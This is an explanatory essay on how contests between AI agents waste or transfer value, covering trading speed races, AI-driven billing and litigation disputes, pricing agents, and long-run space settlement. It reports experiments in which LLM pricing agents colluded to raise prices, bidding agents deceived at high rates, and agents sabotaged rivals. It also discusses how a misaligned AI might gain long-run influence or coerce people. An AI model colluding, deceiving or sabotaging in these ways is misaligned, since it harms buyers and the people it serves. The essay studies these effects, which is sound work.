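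Major stock exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions as their main way of trading, probably in part because they earn money by selling fast connections and space near their computers. Some have tried a milder remedy called a speed bump, which is a short, deliberate delay. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) found that delaying everyone equally in a laboratory market had little effect on how much participants invested in speed. An equal delay doesn't change how much it is worth to be faster than others. Investment fell by 20% when the firms that had posted offers could cancel them without delay.

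### Selling a head start

A platform can also keep the race but sell an advantage in it. Arbitrum processed transactions in order of arrival until April 2025, when it introduced an auction called Timeboost. Every minute, bots submit secret bids for an express lane. The highest bidder wins and pays the amount of the second-highest bid. For the next minute, the network delays everyone else's transactions by a fifth of a second.

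Capponi and Zhu model the competition as a Tullock contest between at least three equal traders, who can improve their chances of winning by sending more copies of the same transaction. They prove that the auction reduces the traders' total effort. The auction's winner puts in more effort than before, because each of its copies is now more likely to come first. The other traders' copies are less likely to come first, so they reduce their effort, by more in total than the winner increases its own. The theorem also covers spending on faster equipment, as long as each further unit of speed costs at least as much as the last and some technical conditions hold.

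Suppose three traders compete for a prize of 100 credits and each copy of a transaction costs 1 credit in fees. Without an auction, each sends about 22 copies. With a moderate head start for sale, the winner sends about 27 and the others fewer than 10 each. The prize ends up in these places:

| | Without the auction | With the auction |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for copies of the transaction | 67 | 46 |
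| Payment for the head start | 0 | 46 |
| Left for the three traders | 33 | 8 |

If half of each fee covers real computing costs, the loss falls from about 33 credits to 23. The platform receives 46 credits from the auction and gives up 21 in fees. The rest of its extra revenue comes out of the traders' profits. Capponi and Zhu prove that total revenue always rises in this version of the model, where fees go to the platform and each copy costs the same.

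They tested these predictions by comparing Arbitrum with four other networks in the two months before and after the auction began. They counted identical transactions that the same sender repeated within two seconds. Relative to the other networks, repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of normal variation), and revenue rose by a similar amount. A simpler before-and-after comparison of Arbitrum alone implies that repeated transactions fell by 36–44% and revenue roughly doubled. That revenue includes only the fees from failed repeats and the auction payments.

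This is good evidence that the auction replaced some wasteful effort with payments, but only one network adopted it, and the study followed it for two months. The auction did not end the waste. Speculative attempts still used about 22% of Arbitrum's gas in late 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, who measure them differently.

Selling a head start also does less for ordinary investors than a batch auction would. A firm that posts an offer still loses £20 when a faster program takes it at an outdated price, so it still needs a wider spread. Selling the head start only sends more of that £20 to the platform and less to the racers and their suppliers. It also gives the platform a reason to keep such opportunities valuable, because programs will pay for a head start only if being first is profitable.

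## What happens when AI systems fight over bills and lawsuits?

Unlike a trading program, which wins a race by arriving first, hospitals and litigants have to persuade someone, and they increasingly use AI to do it. Much of this software handles a single step, such as drafting a letter, and people often check the result, so it is less independent than the AI agents in the experiments.

### From the doctor's notes to the appeal

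American insurers pay hospitals according to codes that describe each patient's diagnoses and treatment. Codes for more complicated cases bring higher payments. AI can now take part at every stage:

1. A program called an ambient scribe listens to the doctor and patient and drafts the notes.
2. Coding software searches the notes and the rest of the patient's record for conditions the hospital can bill for.
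3. The insurer's software checks the claim. It may refuse payment or replace the code with a cheaper one, which is known as downcoding.
4. The hospital's software drafts an appeal, which the insurer then has to review.

Some treatments also need the insurer's approval in advance, which is called prior authorization. Providers use AI to write requests for this approval, and insurers use AI to sort and assess them.

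In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) discussed these tools with leaders of hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. According to PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), several participants had seen "bot wars", in which automated replies multiply the messages about a single request. One provider complained, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

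Suppose a hospital bills a visit at $200 instead of $150 and the patient receives the same care. The extra $50 is a transfer from the insurer to the hospital, and if the insurer downcodes the claim to $150, the money moves back. The loss is the staff time and computing that both sides spend on the dispute, plus any harm to patients who wait for treatment. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) puts the average cost of reworking a denied claim at $25 for a medical practice. That would be half of the disputed $50, before counting the insurer's costs.

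PHTI cites estimates that each round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer $40–50 and the provider $20–30. Three rounds use up $180–240 between them, whoever wins. If AI cut the cost of each round to a quarter but raised the number of rounds from three to twelve, the total would stay the same. Spending in Tullock's contest similarly stays the same when effort becomes cheaper.

Some of this spending is useful. Prior authorization may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. That saves real resources if the treatments it prevents would not have helped, but if they would have, the insurer saves money by leaving the patient worse off.

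### An extra $2.3 billion

The best-known figure for this fight comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, one of the sides. Its *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing...* estimates that about $2.3 billion of spending "may be tied to" more aggressive coding with AI: $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients.

In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose by 13 percentage points in the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, and by about 4 points in the rest. They looked most closely at anaemia after childbirth. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, its share of maternity admissions rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood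 transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

Wennberg and colleagues attribute just under 2 percentage points of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member to this kind of coding. However, they infer AI's role from the timing, without comparing hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't, and they acknowledge that hospitals were already billing for more severe cases before generative AI arrived. They estimate $22 million for the anaemia code alone and do not explain how the association reached $2.3 billion.

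Hospitals dispute the interpretation. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (August 2026) attributes the change to sicker patients, simpler cases moving out of hospitals, new coding rules and more accurate records. The association, which lobbies for hospitals, accuses some insurers of automatically downcoding claims without reading the medical records, which forces hospitals into costly appeals. It also points out that insurers themselves have an incentive to exaggerate illness when the government pays them more for sicker members.

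Shawn Stack, an analyst at HFMA, an association of healthcare finance professionals, objects in its article *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many cases of anaemia with iron or observation, so a missing transfusion does not make the diagnosis wrong. That is a fair criticism of the transfusion figures, but it does not explain the audit results. Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher, suggests in the same article that the truth is "probably somewhere in between" more complex care and higher prices for the same care.

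The insurers' argument implies that most of the $2.3 billion is a transfer. If hospitals gave the same care and received more for it, the money moved to them from insurers, and eventually from the employers and patients who pay the premiums. If patients were sicker, much of the money paid for additional care. Either way, the figure doesn't measure the resources used in the dispute itself.

One vendor of coding software advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent, which gives a rough idea of hospitals' costs. If that return were typical, hospitals would have paid about $460 million for an extra $2.3 billion. Some of the $460 million would be the vendors' profit, which is also a transfer. Insurers' spending on countermeasures would be an additional cost.

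### Has AI saved more than it wastes?

None of these sources measures the net loss. PHTI cites an estimate that administrative complexity wastes $266 billion a year in American healthcare, but that figure covers far more than disputes and mostly reflects problems older than AI. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI has lowered the average cost per claim after including the price of the AI. PHTI's conclusions rest partly on a closed discussion among people whose organisations are parties to these disputes, so they are better evidence of what those organisations have noticed than of how much they have lost.

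| Effect | Transfer, loss or saving? | Available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Higher codes for the same care | Transfer to hospitals | Up to $2.3 billion, by the insurers' estimate |
| Downcoding of correct claims | Transfer to insurers | No total |
| Rounds of prior authorization | Mostly loss | $60–80 per round for both sides together |
| Doctors' time freed by scribes | Saving | About two hours per doctor per year |
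| Approval during the patient's visit | Saving | 88% fewer appeals in one pilot |

The scribe figures suggest that the transfers can be much larger than the savings. PHTI reports that one hospital system's revenue rose by about $1,000 per provider per month, or $12,000 a year, after it introduced a scribe. Even if a doctor's time is worth $200 an hour, the two hours saved are worth only $400. The revenue figure comes from research on customers of Suki, which sells scribes. Better notes may have other benefits, such as less tiring work.

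Approval during the visit seems more promising because it prevents disputes. In a pilot by Optum Rx and the Cleveland Clinic, software checked requests against the insurer's rules and found missing information early. Optum Rx, which belongs to the same group as a large insurer, reported 68% fewer denials for missing information as well as the fall in appeals. But most such disputes concern paperwork, and filling in the form correctly can't settle a real disagreement about whether a patient needs treatment.

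More appeals can sometimes be better. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose, only 12% of refusals are appealed, but 82% of those appeals succeed. Some of the patients who did not appeal probably also had good cases. AI that made appealing easier would create more work for insurers, but it might get these patients treatment they should have had.

### More legal work for the same result

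In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect a similar escalation in lawsuits. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and briefs, from the result a client wants, such as a favourable settlement. A better brief helps a client mainly if it is better than the opponent's. When AI makes both sides more productive, each has to produce more to keep the same chance of winning.

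Their main evidence comes from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests. Digital search tools should have made discovery cheaper, but computers also multiplied the documents available, and each side could use them to raise the other's costs. One side can demand far more than it needs, while the other can bury a damaging email among thousands of irrelevant ones. Lawyers who charge by the hour earn more from the extra work, so they have little reason to object.

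Large companies reported that their average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association for defence lawyers estimated that the parties exchange more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Curl and colleagues accept that this evidence is too limited to establish the effect of digitisation. The companies may have faced more or larger lawsuits, and defence lawyers have an interest in showing that discovery is excessive. Still, the figures show that major litigation remained expensive despite better search tools.

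Even before generative AI, some lawsuits cost at least as much as the amount at stake. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost each side $500,000.

High costs also affect cases that never reach trial. If a company would have to spend $60,000 searching its records to fight a baseless lawsuit, it would do better to settle for $30,000, even if it were certain to win. That payment is a transfer and wastes little, but the plaintiff could demand it only because the defence was so expensive. Abramowicz, in *Law's Cost Disease*, therefore expects cheaper legal work to make companies with strong defences less willing to pay such settlements. If AI cut the cost of the search to $6,000, the company would pay at most $6,000 to avoid it, unless the plaintiff responded by demanding ten times as many documents.

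### What has changed in American courts

Early evidence comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving people without lawyers was about 11% for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not become less common, so most of the increase seems to consist of additional disputes.

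Activity within each case also increased. For people without lawyers, the average number of court record entries in the first 180 days rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. For cases with lawyers, it rose 23%. Cases did not end sooner. The increase in activity fits the prediction that both sides will do more work, and Shah and Levy warn of an arms race.

But more entries do not necessarily mean more spending. With 38% more entries, total spending would stay the same if AI made each entry about 28% cheaper, and would fall by 31% if AI halved the cost of each. The records don't show what the entries cost the parties, and some entries are court orders. The increase is better evidence of a growing burden on judges, who have to deal with more documents even when they cost almost nothing to write.

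Spending on lawyers has not fallen either. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report that revenue at the largest American law firms grew by 13% in 2025, while the hours they billed hardly changed. Clients therefore mainly paid more per hour, which suggests a transfer to the firms more than an increase in lawyers' work. All three authors work for micro1, a company that tests legal AI.

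AI may not be the only cause of these changes. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved its effect, although a detector flagged AI-written text in 18% of the complaints they sampled from early 2026 and in almost none from before 2023. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement also push people into court without lawyers. It also questions whether detectors work reliably on legal documents. Zhang and colleagues still found an increase of 6.6 percentage points when they compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend.

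### When one side had no lawyer

The arms-race argument assumes that both sides were already fighting, but many people with legal problems are not. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, even though many of the lawsuits have no merit.

These defaults waste very little. If a collector sues someone for $2,000 and nobody replies, the money changes hands after a few minutes of a court's time. But the person may not have owed it. Suppose AI helps them contest the claim and win, at a combined cost of $300 to both sides and the court. Together they are $300 worse off than after a default, but the person keeps $2,000 they didn't owe. If collectors come to expect such replies, they may also stop filing baseless claims, which would save everyone money. Reducing the loss from conflict is therefore a poor goal by itself, because the cheapest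 way to achieve it is for the weaker side to give up.

So far, the evidence that AI helps people win is weak. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints filed by people without lawyers in two large categories of federal cases. Complaints that looked AI-written cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The people who filed them won no more often. AI may encourage people to bring weaker cases, or it may produce complaints that look professional but are poorly argued, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

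Cohen-Sasson points out that if people file more claims and the success rate stays the same, more claims succeed. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of cases that people without lawyers settled within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 per quarter. Dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500 per quarter, and outright wins remained below 1%. Some of the additional settlements presumably compensated people who would otherwise have got nothing, while others may have been payments to end weak claims.

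Cohen-Sasson adds that people can value a hearing even if they lose. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* quotes Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge, who has seen better arguments from people without lawyers but also a convincing brief that cited nonexistent cases. Judges and opposing lawyers have to spend time checking such citations.

### Making the same transfer for less

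Shared rules would help most with prior authorization. Four large insurers together require it for more than 5,000 procedures, but only 3% of those need approval from all four. From January 2027, a federal rule will require many government-funded plans to let providers' software look up the requirements and receive decisions electronically. PHTI's participants also wanted insurers to publish their medical policies in a form that software can read and to explain each refusal. These changes would prevent many mistakes, but each insurer could still set its own standard for which treatments are necessary.

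Insurers could also skip the review in return for a lower price. Suppose reviewing a $500 scan costs the insurer $45 and the clinic $25, and stops one scan in ten. The insurer then spends an average of $495 per request. If it paid $485 for every scan without review, it would save $10, and the clinic would avoid the paperwork and be paid for every scan. Administrative costs would fall by $70 per request. If a scan costs $300 to perform, the unnecessary tenth would add an average of $30, leaving a net saving of $40. That saving would disappear if clinics ordered many more scans.

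PHTI's participants generally favoured lower prices for codes that AI has made more common. Price cuts can reverse the transfer without ending the waste. Suppose every hospital bills $100 million, and coding software that costs $1 million raises this by 5%. If insurers cut prices to match, hospitals that use the software are back at $100 million but still pay for it. A hospital that dropped it would save $1 million and lose almost $5 million. Hospitals that never bought it, which tend to be smaller and more rural, would also lose almost $5 million. Wennberg and colleagues suggest tying codes more closely to test results and treatment, which would reduce the reward for searching records. However, tying payment to treatment can encourage unnecessary treatment.

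Courts can limit how much each side files. Under a 20-page limit, AI can improve a brief but cannot turn it into 200 pages that the opponent has to answer. Curl and colleagues also describe ways to replace the two sides' competing efforts with a single neutral one. A judge can appoint one expert, paid by both sides, or a special master, an independent official who can settle disputes over which documents each side must hand over.

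Arbitration moves a dispute to a private decision-maker and can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. Curl and colleagues suggest AI arbitration as an option if both sides freely choose it. But companies often impose arbitration on customers and employees through contracts they cannot negotiate. If the company also chooses a procedure that favours it, arbitration reduces the value lost in the dispute but also transfers value from the customer or employee to the company.

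Limits on filing lawsuits have a similar drawback. A higher court fee would discourage weak claims and turn part of the wasted effort into revenue for the courts, as higher fees did for blockchain operators. It would also keep out people with good claims and little money, unless courts waived it for them. Shah and Levy instead suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a faster procedure, and letting judges use AI themselves. These measures would make cases cheaper to decide without making them harder to bring, although the lower cost might attract more claims.

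## When does rivalry between AI agents benefit everyone else?

Lawsuits and billing disputes often harm outsiders, but a price war can benefit customers by more than the sellers lose. If the AI agents setting the prices agree to end it, their agreement can therefore destroy value.

### What a price war is worth

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 20 credits per unit. At a price of *P* credits, buyers together want 100 − *P* units. If competition pushes the price down to 20, the sellers only cover their costs, and buyers purchase 80 units. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 100 credits and the least keen just over 20, so the buyers' total gain is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200 credits.

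If the sellers jointly charge 60, buyers take only 40 units. The sellers gain 40 × 40 = 1,600, which is the most they can earn together, and the buyers gain ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. The buyers lose 2,400 credits compared with competition, of which 1,600 are a transfer to the sellers. Nobody receives the other 800, because buyers go without 40 units that they value at more than the cost of making them.

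| Price | Buyers gain | Sellers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,050 | −900 | 3,150 |
| 20 | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 |
| 25 | 2,813 | 375 | 3,188 |
| 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

A small price rise is almost a pure transfer. The value destroyed grows with the square of the rise, so charging 5 credits above cost destroys about 13 credits and charging 40 above cost destroys 800.

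A price war that cuts the price from 60 credits to 20 is negative-sum for the sellers, who together lose 1,600, but the total for sellers and buyers rises by 800. That gain would disappear if the sellers used up more than 800 credits on the fight itself, for example on rival marketing campaigns.

### Why pricing agents keep the peace

At a price of 60, each of the two sellers earns 800 credits per round. If one cuts its price to 59, it takes every customer and earns 1,599 credits (39 × 41) that round. But if the other responds by cutting its price to cost, the first seller loses 800 credits in every later round in exchange for a one-time gain of 799. With eight sellers, each earns only 200 per round, so undercutting gains 1,399, and it takes seven rounds of lost profit to cancel that gain. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain when there are more sellers, and easier when agents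 notice and respond to price cuts quickly.

In the study that included the fight over programming languages, Anthropic also had between three and eight agents compete on price. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

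When the agents could not message each other directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it than an explicit agreement, because fierce competition would also push sellers with identical costs to the same price. Anthropic does not report how high the prices were, so the experiment does not show how much buyers lost.

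### From learning algorithms to language models

Economists worried about this before language models could set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied pricing programs that use a simple method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a score for every price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the best score but sometimes tries one at random, then updates that price's score according to the profit. Two such programs, which could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market, gained 70–90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought.

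If one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both gradually returned to the high price. When the researchers removed the programs' memory or had them give much less weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared. This suggests that the threat of retaliation kept prices high. But in a typical case the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. At one price change a day, that would take more than 2,300 years, although prices began to rise much earlier.

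The result also depends on the learning method and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other learning methods in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. After ten million rounds, prices were near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings.

Language models do not need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and had them set prices for 300 rounds. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices. They charged most when they were reminded of the profit goal, and less when they were told that a lower price usually sells more.

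The researchers then went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had without that sentence, so concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices. The researchers later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

### High prices that help nobody

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) measured what happened to buyers as well as sellers. Each simulated market had four sellers, which used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with little or no reasoning. The sellers could see each other's past prices but could not communicate. Their products differed slightly, so they made some profit even under competition. The table shows averages over the last 50 of 200 rounds, rescaled so that the total gain under competition is 100. Some rows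 do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Market | Buyers gain | Sellers gain | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, in theory | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Full collusion, in theory | 27 | 60 | 13 |
| Four Claude sellers | 37 | 52 | 10 |
| Four Gemini sellers | 17 | 50 | 33 |
| Four DeepSeek sellers | 64 | 33 | 3 |
| Four GPT sellers | 22 | 19 | 60 |
| One seller of each kind | 73 | 25 | 2 |

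In the Claude markets, nearly three-quarters of what buyers lost went to the sellers. In the GPT markets, buyers and sellers both did worse than under competition. Each unit cost the sellers 1, and they would have earned the most by charging about 2.05, but prices averaged 2.62. The GPT agents' plans included no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to their rivals, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. These were among the smallest models on the market, and stronger ones would probably notice that they were losing customers.

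High prices can also transfer profit from one seller to another. When two Gemini sellers shared a market with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The Gemini sellers kept prices up and rarely responded when undercut, while the DeepSeek sellers took more of the profit. A regulator looking for the seller that raised prices would therefore find one that gained less from the increase.

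### How far do these results generalise?

Firms in real markets differ from one another more than copies of one model do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than competitive prices. This markup fell to 10% when one agent's instructions favoured immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

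Sellers raised prices by 36% when there were three of them, by 11% when there were four and by only 3% when there were five. Anthropic's experiment had up to eight agents, but its private channel and public listings board may have made coordination easier. Its results also don't show whether larger groups colluded as successfully as smaller ones.

How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language models kept prices high when they chose a new price every round after seeing the full history of their rivals' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models saw only summaries of past results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds.

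People may also decline to use a pricing program or overrule it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports that giving people this choice greatly reduced the effect on prices and sometimes reversed it.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often or responding faster to rivals. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), Clark and Ershov, two members of that team, report that adoption raised profit margins by about 15%. Stations without local competitors had no such increase, which suggests that the software weakened competition and did not merely predict demand better.

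In places with two or three petrol stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. Drivers probably bought nearly as much petrol as before, so most of the extra margin was a transfer from drivers to stations. But the software was older and simpler than today's language models, and the researchers could not tell whether competing stations used the same program.

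AI pricing has since spread to many sectors, as Avaradi, Liu and Zhao (2026) note in *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*, but there is still little field evidence on language models that set prices by themselves.

Competition law is poorly suited to stopping this. Most countries forbid agreements between competitors, but a firm that buys pricing software on its own has made no such agreement. A single fast algorithm may be enough to raise prices. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, by Brown and MacKay, models an algorithm that follows a lasting rule, which makes it profitable for a slower rival to keep its price high. Buyers can then be worse off than under full collusion. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing programs in simulated markets to see how they respond when a competitor cuts its price.

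### When peace helps buyers

Sellers on a website such as Amazon also bid for adverts in the most visible places on the page. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found in simulations that learning algorithms can coordinate on lower bids, which reduces sellers' costs. If shoppers look at only a few products, this can bring prices below the competitive level.

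Suppose that in the earlier example, fierce bidding for adverts adds 20 credits per unit to the sellers' cost, so the price is 40. Buyers gain 1,800, the platform collects 1,200, and the sellers gain nothing. If the sellers stop bidding and charge 30, buyers gain 2,450 and the sellers 700. The total gain rises from 3,000 to 3,150, even though the sellers charge more than the product costs them. The platform loses its advertising income but could recover some of it through a commission on the extra sales.

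Data on about 2 million Amazon products fit this account. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices were lower where pricing algorithms were common and shoppers compared few products, but higher where shoppers compared many. The evidence is indirect because Zhao and Berman inferred which sellers used algorithms from how their prices moved together.

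### When a price war backfires

Buyers can lose from a price war if it drives sellers out of the market. Suppose two sellers in the example cut their price to 10, half their cost. Buyers gain an extra 850 credits a year while the war lasts. If one seller then goes bankrupt and the other charges 60, buyers lose 2,400 a year compared with a price of 20, so one year of monopoly cancels their gains from almost three years of the price war.

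The survivor can keep charging 60 only if new sellers stay out. AI may make it cheaper to start a rival business, but the survivor's agent could cut its price within seconds of a newcomer's arrival, which would discourage new sellers. Lee's experiment could not test this because all four sellers stayed in the market throughout, even in the seven of the 220 runs where average prices fell below cost.

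Even a price war that stops at cost can hurt buyers. If developing the product costs 500 credits and the price will immediately fall to 20, no firm will develop it, because none could recover the 500. Buyers will then lose the whole 3,200.

### What winning requires

Rivalry helps outsiders when an agent can win only by offering them something better, and hurts them when the agent can win just by harming its rival. Suppose seller A can spend 100 credits either on cutting its unit cost from 20 to 10 or on knocking seller B's website offline.

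With the lower cost, A can charge just under 20 and take every customer. It gains about 700 after the initial expense, and the buyers keep their gain of 3,200. If B later copies the method and the price falls to 10, the buyers' gain rises to 4,050. If A instead sabotages B and takes it offline, A can charge 60 and gain 1,500, while the buyers' gain falls to 800. Sabotage destroys 900 credits in total but earns A more than twice as much as better production does, so buyers need rules that prevent it.

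Outsiders gain just as little when coding agents delete each other's work, or when trading programs compete to act a few microseconds sooner.

Deception also lets an agent win without offering anything better. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents that bid against each other had a deception rate above 84% even when their instructions did not mention it. Explicit permission to deceive made them fabricate more but did not help them win. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites several studies in which agents became less honest when honesty conflicted with their payoff, and proposes that marketplaces penalise dishonest agents through their reputations.

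The rules of a marketplace can decide whether competition helps its customers. A platform that ranks sellers by verified price and delivery time makes their agents compete to serve buyers. If it instead ranks sellers by how few complaints they receive, without checking the complaints, each agent has a reason to file false complaints against rival sellers.

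## What would conflict between very powerful AI systems cost in the long run?

A court or a marketplace can change its rules when AI agents waste too much on fighting each other. AI systems more capable than any human institution might have no authority above them to set such rules, and they might fight over far more. Nearly all usable matter and energy lies outside the solar system, and advanced AI could probably build self-copying probes to reach it. No data exist on such a conflict, so arguments about how much value it would destroy are speculative, but they are based on the same ideas about contests and bargaining as arguments about smaller conflicts.

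### A race that selects for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson models the settlement of space as a wave that spreads from star to star. Settlers land at an "oasis", such as a star with planets, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first.

Suppose each colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 survives the journey. It then founds ten new colonies, more than it needs to keep its line going. Descendants that launched sooner with fewer seeds, or put more resources into making each seed faster, could pull ahead of the rest, and others could then overtake them in the same way. This continues until launching any sooner or making seeds any faster would make the line die out. In Hanson's notation, a colony with resources *R*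 that uses *C* on each seed can launch *R*/*C* seeds. One in *A* survives, so the colony founds *R*/(*CA*) new colonies. Settlers at the front travel as fast as they can while keeping this number at 1.

Settlers at the front who stop to build something else fall behind. After enough generations, those still at the front mainly value whatever keeps them there. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

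Hanson wanted to explain how a wave of settlers could have passed our part of the universe and left so much of it visibly unused. In his model, racers leave behind resources that support only slow growth because those resources are not worth their time. The model therefore does not imply that a race would use up everything, and Hanson does not calculate what share it would use up.

The burnt resources may be the smaller part of the loss. If the settlers who end up with the universe want only to spread, even the resources they leave intact will produce little that anyone else values. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be a precedent. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the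 same amount of land, so farmers tended to win the fights over land.

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or an advantage for defenders large enough that each power can ignore its competitors. In Hanson's (2008) *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the outcome likewise depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

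### Racing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argues that settlers with aims beyond expansion need not fall behind those who only want to expand. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people who lead happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand just as fast as the Locusts by waiting until they reach the most distant galaxies to start spending resources on happiness.

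Their probes would have to carry instructions to do this, but these would add very little to the vast store of technical data that any probe needs. Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might slow a probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, much less than the differences that meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would cause.

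Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are close enough to reach, so the race ends before that handicap can decide it. The probes can also correct errors in their software by comparing spare copies, so their goals need not drift over generations as animal traits do. Nobody gains by burning up the last galaxies to travel faster, because there is nowhere further to go. If the two civilisations start out equal, each should end up with about half of the reachable galaxies, mostly intact. This assumes that settlers can defend what they hold without using up most of it.

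How much energy the racers use depends partly on physics. A probe that travels at 99.9% of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one at 99%. Over a billion light years, it arrives about 9 million years earlier. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes more than three times the energy, but saves only another 900,000 years. That lead could still decide the race if the first to arrive takes the whole galaxy, just as a few microseconds can decide which trading program gets a trade. However, the racers can use only the energy they can extract in time, and a star releases its energy over millions or billions of years.

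Longer jumps would also weaken the selection that drives Hanson's model. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. *Space races* points out that such jumps leave few generations for selection to act on. Rivalry within a civilisation could still lead it to use more resources to travel faster.

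Rivals might also compete by sending more probes, or warships, instead of faster ones. If this worked like Tullock's contest, two equal rivals would use up resources worth half of each galaxy they fought over. The waste could therefore be anything from a tiny fraction of the total to about half of it. The amount depends largely on whether extra effort keeps improving the odds after the first few probes, which nobody yet knows.

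### Copying a rival's strategy

The Eudaimonians keep up by doing what the Locusts do. Paul Christiano (2019) discusses a general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI (one whose goals people don't share) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. They could decide later how to use it.

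Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and 99 groups of people control 1% each. If every group can copy the AI's strategy, the AI should still have about 1% in the end. But if the AI spends half its resources on weapons and the groups copy it, everyone keeps the same share of a total that is half as large. Copying can therefore prevent a transfer to the most aggressive side without preventing any of the loss.

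The assumption can fail in several ways. People can copy an AI's strategy only if they have AI systems of their own that reliably serve them. People need food and breathable air, so an AI that needs neither can threaten them with a plague and is less vulnerable to the same threat. Someone who manipulates what people want also changes what their AI systems do. Christiano adds that people who care less than their rivals about the distant future will have less influence over it, and that some people may hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

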